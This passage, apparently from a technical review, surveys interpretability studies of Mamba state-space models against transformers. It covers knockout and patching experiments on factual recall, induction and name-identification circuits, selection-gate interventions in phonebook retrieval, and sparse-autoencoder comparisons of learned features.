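On 700 facts, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer most near the start of the network, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name, and in layers 43 to 48, which apparently carry information about the subject to later tokens. Blocking the other words in early and middle layers lowered the probability by up to 50%. The method cannot show whether the final token gets information about the subject directly or through a token in between, because it blocks both routes.

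Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut links to one token at a time by setting hidden attention weights to zero. They used 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison answered correctly, and cut the links in nine consecutive layers at once. This is how cutting links into the final token affected the probability of the correct answer:

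| Source of the link | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
| Words stating the relation | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Large drop in the earliest layers, fading later |
| First token of the prompt | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |
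| Final token itself | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |

The dependence on the subject is the best-supported similarity, since it appeared at every model size and agrees with Sharma and colleagues' blocking experiment. Some of the differences also seem to extend beyond GPT-2. The newer transformer families Llama 3 and Mistral likewise made little use of the link from the final token to itself, and nearly all of these models depended on the first token. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba showed the same drop and rise as Mamba-1.

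When Endy and colleagues cut the final token's link to itself in Mamba-1's last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain this rise, and it is hard to interpret. It may occur because the cut puts the model into a state that ordinary text never produces, a risk they acknowledge for knockout experiments in general.

Endy and colleagues also cut links in only some of a layer's channels, which they call features. Each channel keeps a fraction $\bar A^{\,s}$ of its memory, where $\bar A = \exp(A)$ comes from the weights and $s$ is the sum of the step sizes $\Delta$ since the information was written. If $s = 5$, a channel with $\bar A = 0.99$ keeps 95% and one with $\bar A = 0.5$ keeps 3%. They compared the slowest-decaying third of channels with the fastest-decaying third.

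Cutting the subject's links to the final token in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast channels did almost nothing. This is partly expected from the arithmetic, because information about the subject has already decayed in the fast channels by the final token. The result is still a useful check that the decay rates in the weights indicate which channels carry information between distant tokens. For links from the relation words, the first token or the final token, cutting the slow channels and cutting the fast channels had similar effects.

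Endy and colleagues argue that single links can be cut in Mamba, because their simple method reproduces patterns known from transformers. The method does find strong effects, but information still leaks through the convolution. A cut at the subject's last token leaves information about the subject in the following positions, which usually contain the relation words.

### Induction in a transformer and in Mamba

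Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. After "A B C A", a model should predict B, because B followed A before. A transformer typically does this with two attention heads, as in the "Dursley" example, and the early head stores the link between A and B at B's position.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, searched for the equivalent in the 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba-1. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach the output only along chosen routes. Their test sequences were random, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart.

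They worked backwards from the output. They replaced the state just before the second A with its value from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. The next most consistent effect was in layer 20, where the logit fell by 0.7 to 2, and most other layers had little or no effect. They then patched layer 17 at individual positions, before and after the convolution. The table shows the change in B's logit across the five distances.

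| Value patched in layer 17 | Token changed in the altered sequence | Patch at A | Patch at B | Patch at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution input, $x_t$ | A | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |
| Convolution input, $x_t$ | B | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Convolution output, $\tilde x_t$ | B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |

Before the convolution, the information about A and B is at their respective positions. After it, the relevant information is at C, the token after B. The layer writes the pair to its state there and retrieves B when A appears again. The convolution and the state thus serve the same functions as the transformer's early and later heads, respectively.

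Wang and colleagues call the one-position shift "Off-by-One". The architecture does not require it, because the convolution at B already has access to both A and B, so the layer could write the pair there. The researchers do not know why Mamba writes it at the next token instead.

### When a patch at the expected token misses the mechanism

An experimenter who knew only the transformer circuit would patch layer 17's convolution output at B and see no change, and might conclude that the layer plays no part in induction. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*.

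They trained small models on associative recall, in which a model sees a list of keys and values and then has to give the value for one of the keys. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for instance, the answer is 3. They changed the relevant key, which removes the information needed to answer, and then restored the original vector at one position in the input to the second layer. These are the resulting probabilities of the correct answer for the largest models, with 32 pairs in each list:

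| Model | Original | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

Restoring the value token is enough in the transformer, as expected from the induction circuit, but has almost no effect in Mamba. This suggested that Mamba did not link keys to values before the query and instead looked up the answer directly in its first layer.

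Patches inside the layer showed that Mamba does link the key to the value, but at a position the earlier patches had not tested. Arora and colleagues restored the first layer's convolution output at individual positions, and recall recovered when they restored it at the next key in the list, one position after the value. This happened in nine of the ten models that had learned the task to any useful degree.

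The shift also affects how to interpret the knockout results. If Mamba writes part of its information about a subject one position late, that information enters the state at the first word of the relation. Some of Mamba's apparent dependence on relation words in late layers could therefore be dependence on the subject. Comparing knockouts of the first relation word with knockouts of the rest would help separate the two.

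However, Mamba models do not all write key-value pairs at the same position. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates or nonlinearities, with a convolution that covered only two tokens. This model wrote each pair at the value token. A two-token convolution no longer covers the key at the next position.

Koren and colleagues describe the state of this model as a compressed lookup table. If $k_n$ and $v_n$ are the vectors for the key and value of fact $n$, the state and its output for a query $q$ are

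$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n \cdot q)$$

If all the keys were perpendicular, only the matching value would remain. A small state cannot keep thousands of possible keys perpendicular, so every other stored fact adds some noise. With $N$ memory slots, an embedding width of $D$, $F$ facts in the text and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they derive the probability of correct recall for one query as approximately

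$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 16 facts, 16 slots and 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts 97% recall at a width of 64 and 61% at a width of 32. Trained linear models followed the curve closely. The full Mamba layer did too, but only after Koren and colleagues adjusted a constant to fit, so the formula is less of an explanation there.

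Both groups found that recall fails without the convolution, but this depends on the task. When Arora and colleagues tested a version of the task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba learned it without a convolution, reaching 93.4%. In that case, restoring the value token did bring back the answer, as in a transformer. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) likewise reports a two-stage mechanism in both transformers and models with SSM layers, in which one head condenses a segment of the text into a single token and a later head retrieves the requested information.

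### Indirect object identification in Mamba-370M

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task closer to ordinary language. In a typical prompt, three friends named Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the next sentence stops after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 gets about 96% of these prompts right.

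They mainly used resample ablation, a form of noising that substitutes values from a prompt where a changed name changes the answer. Each ablation changed only one layer's input at one token and left the residual stream intact for later layers. Of the model's 48 layers, numbered from 0, layers 0 and 39 had by far the largest effects. These two layers also stood out when they removed a layer's output entirely, although they could remove about half of the layers together with little loss of accuracy.

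A layer can be important because it moves information between tokens or because it transforms each token in place. To distinguish these, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed altered values into the convolutions of all the layers, so that none could carry the original names forward. They then restored the layers one by one, choosing the most helpful each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every final set of restored layers. Layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so it seems to mostly transform each token in place.

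In layer 39, the names entered the state one position late, as in the induction circuit. An earlier layer could have caused the delay, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the terms of layer 39's convolution separately. Only the term that reads the previous token mattered, so this convolution causes the delay. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in the smaller Mamba.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the names stored in layer 39. For each name, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the layer's convolution output at the token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Such a high success rate would be unlikely if they were wrong about where or how the layer stores names.

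The averages also showed that the model represents a name differently when it is repeated. A name's average from any of the three positions in the first sentence worked in the other two, but was much less compatible with the positions in the second sentence. Layer 39's convolution cannot cause this difference, because it covers only the current token and the two before it, and the tokens in "and Lauren" are the same in either sentence. Some earlier layer must therefore mark the repetition.

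To map the rest of the circuit, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every connection between layers without running a separate experiment for each. If $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $\tilde o_i$ is its value on the altered prompt and $M$ is the measure of performance, the score for the connection to layer $j$ is

$$(\tilde o_i - o_i) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,\text{input}_j}$$

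This assumes that performance changes linearly as the patch is applied, so they averaged the derivative over several partial patches. The standard method adds the scores over all tokens. Their positional version keeps a separate score for each token, which matters in a model where the relevant position may be one later than expected.

In the smallest set of connections that still gave about 85% accuracy, removing layer 39's output to later layers at every token except the last lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Layer 39 therefore collects the names and moves the relevant information to the final token.

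Much of the circuit remains unexplained, including the task's central step of choosing the name that appears only once. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not establish what layer 15 contributes, how earlier layers mark a repeated name, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a word. There may also be more than one valid circuit, since *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports non-unique localisation in Mamba-2.

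Research on transformers has met a stricter standard, though on a simpler task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies a small transformer trained on modular addition. The researchers replaced parts of the network with the formulas they believed those parts computed, and performance did not fall and sometimes improved. A similar test of the Mamba circuit would need a formula for how the model chooses between the names.

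## What experiments on Mamba's selection gate show

The circuit studies mostly patched what enters or leaves a whole layer. The selection gate Δ, which sets how much a Mamba layer writes and forgets at each token, is a narrower target. It has no exact transformer counterpart, so researchers can't use a known transformer mechanism as a starting point. Two 2026 studies intervened on the gate directly. Changing it barely affected the model's predictions in one study, but in the other, changing it at ten tokens could decide whether the model answered correctly.

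### The state sink and the attention sink

Many attention heads in trained transformers put most of their weight on the first token, almost regardless of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this for a simple task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. A one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token whenever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the task without putting any weight on the first token. A gate on the attention output also removes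 the need for a sink, because it lets the head output almost nothing wherever its weight goes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added such a gate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang describe a related pattern in Mamba, which they call the state sink. Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that begins a sequence (BOS). Softmax cannot be the cause, because Mamba computes each token's Δ separately, so a large value at BOS doesn't reduce the values at other tokens. A large Δ at a newline could clear old information from the state, but the state is still empty at BOS, so a large Δ there can only strengthen the write.

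Ran-Milo writes that attention sinks, where attention concentrates on the first token, do not appear in Mamba, citing Endy and colleagues, who found that knocking out the first token had little effect. But *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) measured the hidden attention of Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the first token's share grows with depth and dominates the last layers. This is compatible with the knockout result, since a token can have a large weight and still contribute little to a factual answer.

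Nguyen and colleagues also propose a cause that doesn't involve softmax. In a simplified model of Mamba, they prove that the later tokens' vectors almost always converge on the first token's direction or its opposite. They assume that all channels share one gate and one decay rate, and they leave out the convolution and the output gate, so the proof is only suggestive for real models.

### Choosing specialist units and silencing them

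To find the units behind the state sink, Jiang and Zhang treated each channel in Mamba-1 and each head in Mamba-2 as one unit, because each has its own Δ. For each of several token classes, including BOS, newlines and punctuation, they averaged the unit's gate value before the softplus and subtracted its average on a reference set of other tokens. They counted a unit as responding to a class if the difference was above 0.5. BOS specialists respond only to BOS, and dual units respond to exactly two classes.

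In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, 29% of channels are BOS specialists. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, only 5% of heads (254 of 5,120) are BOS specialists, while 35% are dual.

The researchers silenced each unit by setting its output gate to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They then measured the rise in next-token loss on the first eight tokens after BOS and at positions where the next token is a newline. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token is about 2.7 times smaller. As a baseline, they silenced random sets of units of the same size.

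In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 model, silencing the BOS specialists raised the loss after BOS by 3.76 nats more than silencing random channels did. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.13 nats. The channels identified from the gate readings therefore matter for this prediction. The same kind of test on Pythia transformers, with heads chosen by their attention to BOS, gave differences of 0.59 to 2.22 nats.

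### Two nearly separate sets of heads in Mamba-2

In Mamba-2, silencing the BOS specialists also raised the loss more than silencing random heads. Jiang and Zhang then chose a second set of the same size, made up of the heads with the highest activation. The two sets share only 13 of 254 heads in the larger model and 11 of 251 in the smaller one. The table shows, in nats, how much more the loss rose when each set was silenced than when random heads were.

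| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after BOS | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, after BOS | 2.7B, newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest-activation heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| BOS specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest-activation heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

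The second set did more damage than the first in every column, so heads other than the BOS specialists also matter. But the few heads shared by both sets account for much of the damage. In the smaller model, the specialists outside the shared group did less damage than random heads. The unshared heads from each set did more damage than random heads only for newlines in the larger model, so this is the only case where two separate groups each account for part of the effect.

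The newline result also depends on the text. In a related comparison on the larger model, silencing the specialist heads raised the loss by 7.42 nats more than silencing random heads on Wikipedia articles. The difference was only 1.57 nats on a more varied corpus.

Heads with similar gate readings can also have different effects. The gates of dual heads respond to BOS and newlines in nearly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the similarity for random heads is also high, at 0.82 to 0.86. On Wikipedia newlines in the larger model, silencing the dual heads did 5.79 nats less damage than silencing random heads, while silencing the specialists did far more damage.

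Even what belongs to the state sink depends on how researchers measure it. Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four other measures would overlap with their specialists by more than 0.4, where 1 means the sets are identical. The overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, and chance alone would give about 0.05.

### Changing the gate versus silencing the output

In Mamba-2, altering Δ in the specialist heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. A rise of 0.16 nats makes the correct token about 15% less likely, and a rise of 7.3 nats makes it about 1,500 times less likely. If these heads mattered because Δ rises at boundary tokens, removing that rise should have raised the loss about as much as silencing them.

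Jiang and Zhang changed Δ in two ways. In one, they removed the part that depends on the token, leaving a constant step size set by a learned bias. In the other, they replaced Δ with its median. The result shows that these predictions hardly depend on how Δ varies from token to token in these heads. It doesn't show that the heads could work without a gate, because they still write, forget and read after either change.

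The comparison with Mamba-1 is less informative than it looks, because the intervention with the same name set Mamba-1's whole step size to zero. If it applied at every token, as the study's design implies, nothing entered the state, which is close to silencing the channel. After BOS, zeroing Δ in the 2.8-billion-parameter model raised the loss by 1.71 nats, similar to the 1.87 from silencing. The median replacement is a fairer comparison. After BOS, it raised the loss by 0.30 to 0.39 nats in Mamba-1 and by 0.03 to 0.09 in Mamba-2, a much smaller gap between the architectures than with zeroing.

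### The retrieval test and the shared-gate explanation

Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the BOS specialists matter for retrieval. They hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as a success if the average loss on the answer's tokens was below 3 nats. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 each succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none with the BOS specialists silenced. When one random set of the same size was silenced instead, all 30 trials still succeeded.

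In a stricter control, the researchers silenced the same number of non-specialists in each layer, choosing those with the largest gate values overall. Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact every time, so its failure is specific to the BOS specialists and not to strongly activated heads in general. Mamba-1 failed every time, so channels outside its specialists are just as necessary for retrieval. This weakens the contrast in which Mamba-1's gate readings identify the important channels and Mamba-2's do not.

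It is unclear why heads that respond to BOS should matter for a fact hundreds of tokens later. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* describes a two-stage retrieval mechanism that depends on a few heads or channels, some of which store their summary of a segment at the newline that ends it. The BOS specialists might include some of these, but nobody has checked, and by definition the specialists' gates do not respond strongly to newlines.

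Jiang and Zhang suggest that the effect in Mamba-2 is spread over overlapping sets of heads because its channels share gates. A Mamba-1 channel can specialise in one kind of boundary, whereas the single Δ of a Mamba-2 head may have to respond to several.

One experiment tested whether measuring in larger units could produce the difference by itself, by grouping Mamba-1's channels at random and averaging the gate values in each group. Even with 64 channels per group, the share of BOS specialists stayed at about 29%, compared with 5% in Mamba-2, so larger units alone don't reproduce the Mamba-2 pattern. But this is weak evidence that shared gates explain the difference, because averages over 64 random channels are all close to the layer's average, and the grouped channels didn't share a gate during training. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in state size and other respects. A direct test would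 train two models that differ only in whether channels share a gate.

### Phonebook retrieval with the name given first

Retrieval from a long text is a known weakness of Mamba. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) gave 8-billion-parameter models a list of names and phone numbers and then asked for one number. The transformer was almost always right on lists of up to 4,096 tokens, while the Mamba models began to fail beyond about 500 tokens. The Mamba models' wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, so their state had kept part of the number.

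The usual explanation is that a fixed-size state cannot hold the whole list. But a model that sees the name before the list needs to keep only one number. Waleffe and colleagues found that showing the name first helped, but the Mamba models still did worse than the transformer. Yarden and colleagues investigated why, using Waleffe and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 trained mainly for code.

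The main comparison used two versions of each prompt. One flagged the entry the model had to remember by putting the word "target" just before it. In the other, the model had to recognise the name from the instructions at the start. The flag more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks. Both versions had the same list and the same number to remember, so the size of the state cannot explain the gap.

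The researchers then tested where the model lost the information. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's state to identify the target's profession. With the flag, the probe was more accurate and succeeded at earlier layers. Δ also separated the target's digits from other digits more clearly. This suggests that without the flag, the model fails to store or retain the number properly, and that this happens before it reads the number out.

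To test cause and effect, they ran the unflagged prompt but replaced Δ at the number's ten digits with the values from the flagged prompt. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. The reverse replacement lowered the flagged prompt's accuracy to the unflagged level. In Mamba-2, replacing Δ changes how strongly a layer stores the digits without directly changing what it stores.

Multiplying Δ at the same ten tokens had an even larger effect. A large enough factor made retrieval nearly perfect, and a small enough one reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the earlier one-slot example with $A = -1$, raising a step size from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the write and lowers the share of the old state that survives from 90% to 74%. Later entries still erode the number, but its initial trace is stronger. The researchers used the answer to choose the tokens, which is help the model wouldn't normally have. The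 experiment therefore shows that the state can hold the number when the gates store it strongly enough, but it doesn't show that the model can set the gates that way unaided.

### When relevance reaches the gates

A gate can open at the right number only if the token's vector indicates that the number is relevant. Yarden and colleagues trained probes at each layer to distinguish the target entry's last digit from the last digits of other entries. With the flag, a probe could do this after one or two layers, but without it, probe performance levelled off only after nearly ten. Probes given only the layer's gate values needed several more layers in both cases.

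They then patched the gates in the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. Most of the accuracy gain came from adding early-to-middle layers. In the earlier of these layers, a probe could already recover a token's relevance from its vector, but the gates did not yet reflect it well. Patching the whole vector instead of the gates gave a similar pattern, which suggests that badly set gates are the main problem in these layers.

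Yarden and colleagues conclude that relevance reaches the gates too late, but depth may matter less than this wording suggests. Apart from a bias and the softplus, each gate is a linear function of the same token vector that the probe takes as input. If a linear probe can detect relevance in that vector, a gate with suitable weights could respond to it in the same layer. Part of the problem may therefore be what the gates learned to respond to, which further training might fix without a change in design. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether training favours local context or whether computing each gate from a single token's vector is itself a limitation.

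### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used Mamba-2, so the change from channels to heads cannot explain why the gate matters a lot in one and little in the other. The experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Jiang and Zhang | Yarden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | 7.3 and 8 billion parameters |
| Heads changed | 5 to 8%, chosen by their response to BOS | All |
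| Tokens changed | Apparently all | The ten digits of the target number |
| Change to Δ | Replaced with a constant | Replaced from the other prompt, or multiplied |
| Task | Predicting ordinary text after BOS and at newlines | Recalling one number from 150 or 400 entries |
| Measure | Average loss per token | Share of numbers with all ten digits correct |

Neither study ran the other's test, so any explanation of the difference is partly inference. The task probably matters most. In the first eight tokens of a text, a layer has little to forget. With $A = -1$ and a constant step size of 0.1, about 45% of the first token's contribution survives eight more steps, so a model can manage without adjusting Δ. At that rate, almost nothing would survive the 2,000 or more tokens of a 150-entry phonebook. The model then has to use Δ to write the right number strongly and let little of the rest overwrite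 it.

The number of heads altered should matter too. When researchers hold Δ constant in 5% of heads, it can still vary in the other 95%. Yarden and colleagues corrected every head at once, so their result doesn't show how much any particular group contributes.

The measures may also exaggerate the gap, because a small change in loss can accompany a large change in accuracy. If a model samples a ten-digit number and each digit has a 0.95 probability of being right, the whole number is right 60% of the time. If the probability per digit falls to 0.80, the loss rises by only 0.17 nats per token, but the whole number is right 11% of the time. Yarden and colleagues took the most likely digit instead of sampling, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't describe their models.

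These results are compatible with Jiang and Zhang's retrieval test, because the drop from 30 successes to none came from silencing heads, not from changing Δ. Holding Δ constant in the BOS specialists while the model searches a phonebook would connect the two studies. If accuracy stayed the same, the gates that matter for retrieval would have to be in other heads.

### What a claim about location needs

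Localisation can also be non-unique in architectures other than Mamba. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found several different circuits that each reproduced a small network's behaviour perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia transformers and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. Shared gates may make the problem worse in Mamba-2, but it also occurs in models without them.

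Silencing a set of units can also mislead, even with a random control. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small transformer that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular question. The BOS specialists might likewise supply something constant that retrieval depends on. Replacing their outputs with those from a text that hides a different fact would test this.

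Correlations between Δ and a label need similar checks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) examined whether gates in different layers specialise in different market conditions. When the labels did not overlap with the model's inputs, the researchers found no sign of specialisation by layer and withdrew their claim of a hierarchy among the gates.

To show that a set of units matters, researchers therefore need to compare it with random sets and with equally active ones. To show that it carries specific information, they need to replace its values with those from other inputs. To show that the behaviour is located only there, they also need to choose units by a second method and test the units that the two sets don't share. Jiang and Zhang estimate that this last check requires only two more ablation runs. Yarden and colleagues' patches in both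 directions are good evidence that Δ at the ten digits controls retrieval, but they don't show which heads are responsible.

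## Whether transformers and Mamba learn the same features

Mamba and transformers move information between tokens in different ways, but they may still represent the same features of a text. If they do, a list of features found in a transformer would also help researchers understand Mamba. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that separately trained networks end up with similar features and circuits.

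*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates four versions of the universality hypothesis. Two networks can produce the same outputs (functional universality), compute them by the same steps (algorithmic), hold the same information (representational), or have individual parts that do the same job (implementation). Networks can be alike in one of these ways but not the others. Comparing two networks' features mainly tests whether the networks hold the same information.

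### Why individual neurons do not match

Neurons are a poor unit of comparison even between transformers of the same design, because a neuron that is readable on its own may have no counterpart in the same model trained from a different random seed. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together. The difference was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model and about 4% in the small one.

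The basic Mamba design has no feed-forward layers, so it isn't clear which of its activations to compare with a transformer's neurons. Wang and colleagues, whose induction experiments on Mamba-130M appear above, tried the activations after Mamba's SiLU function as the nearest equivalent. They found almost no similarity to the neurons of Pythia-160M, a transformer of about the same size.

Both models have a residual stream, which in this pair is 768 numbers wide. An SAE needs only a set of vectors, so the same procedure works on either model. The two streams use different coordinates, so researchers can't compare feature directions between the models. But they can run both models on the same text and check whether the features activate on the same tokens. The models have to share a tokeniser for this, as Pythia and Mamba do.

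### Matching Pythia's features to Mamba's

Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual stream after each layer, which gave 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each had a dictionary of 24,576 features. They then recorded every feature's activation on a million tokens of web text. If $v_i^P$ is the list of activations for Pythia feature $i$ and $v_j^M$ is the list for Mamba feature $j$, the score for feature $i$ is its best correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer:

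$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^P - \mu_i^P)(v_j^M - \mu_j^M)\big]}{\sigma_i^P\,\sigma_j^M}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The score is 1 when two features rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means no linear relationship. For example, if two features each activate at a constant strength on 1% of tokens, and 80% of those tokens are the same, their correlation is 0.80.

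The average score was 0.74. This number is hard to interpret alone, because an SAE does not learn exactly the same features each time, and neither does a language model. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons that left out the change of architecture:

| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's training run | 0.81 |
| The SAE's training run and the Pythia model's random seed | 0.76 |
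| The SAE's training run, the model's training run and the architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAE on the same model lowers the match score from 1 to 0.81. Using a second Pythia model lowers it to 0.76, and replacing that model with Mamba lowers it to 0.74. This last drop of only 0.02 is much better evidence for shared features than the 0.74 itself, because the same 0.74 would have suggested that architecture matters a lot if the two Pythia models had matched at 0.95.

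The architecture gap may be slightly larger than 0.02 because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature had 589,824 candidate matches in Mamba but only 294,912 in the second Pythia model, and extra candidates can only raise the best score. Matching against every second Mamba layer would remove this advantage. Wang and colleagues also used only one alternative Pythia seed, so it is unclear how much the 0.76 would vary between seeds.

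A small average gap can hide features that one model lacks. For 90% of Pythia's features, the correlation with Mamba ranged from 0.22 lower to 0.14 higher than the correlation with the second Pythia model. The other 10%, about 29,000 features, could include some that are specific to the transformer. Wang and colleagues got similar results, with slightly lower scores, when they replaced Mamba with RWKV.

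The matched features also appear at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's layer $l$ usually has its best match around Mamba's layer $2l$, which is expected if two Mamba blocks do about as much as one transformer layer. The correspondence is looser near the input. When Wang and colleagues looked for matches to Mamba's features in Pythia, Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two, and its first seven matched Pythia's first three. This suggests that simple features occupy a larger share of Mamba's layers than of Pythia's.

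### The closest matches are mostly single tokens

More than 30% of Pythia's features have a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues inspected some pairs and found that the closest were mostly very simple features, such as those that activate only on one punctuation mark, digit or word ending. More complex features tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features respond to the same theme but with different strengths on particular examples. Features that scored below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Complexity ratings from GPT-4o followed the same trend.

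Simple features are weak evidence that two models learned the same thing, since a model may not need to learn them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote explanations of the features, and they scored how well the explanations predicted the activations. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. The scores fell to about chance when each token was given a new random vector every time it appeared.

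A network with random weights still gives the same token similar vectors, which is apparently enough for an SAE to find a feature for that token. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' features mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random Pythia and a random Mamba might therefore both have a feature for the word "the", and these features would correlate almost perfectly.

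Wang and colleagues did not include random models in their comparison. They argue that subtracting the score between the two Pythia models cancels the effect of complexity, because simple features are easy to match in both pairs of models. The subtraction helps isolate the effect of architecture, but it does not show how much of the similarity comes from training. Measuring that would require repeating the matching with a randomly weighted Mamba, or looking only at features that respond to many different tokens.

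Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this control on transformers in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired features by correlation, dropped pairs that responded to punctuation and blanks or had no top tokens in common, and measured whether the remaining features had the same arrangement relative to one another. Between a trained Pythia-70M and a copy with random weights, about 1% of pairs remained, and their arrangements were hardly similar. Between trained models with SAEs of the same quality, 2 to 4% remained. That difference is small, so the arrangements are stronger evidence. With better SAEs on two sizes of Gemma 2, the similarity of the arrangements reached 0.70 in one pair of layers, compared with 0.009 for random pairings.

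### Disagreement between SAEs

Much of the mismatch between models seems to come from the SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

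These figures are not directly comparable with the higher 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for two SAEs on one model, because the studies used different measures and mostly different kinds of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active for each input. They found better agreement with the older kind that Wang and colleagues used, which penalises the total activation. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew. The highest score to expect from a comparison of much larger Mamba and transformer models would therefore probably be lower, so a low score would not by itself show that the architectures had learned different features.

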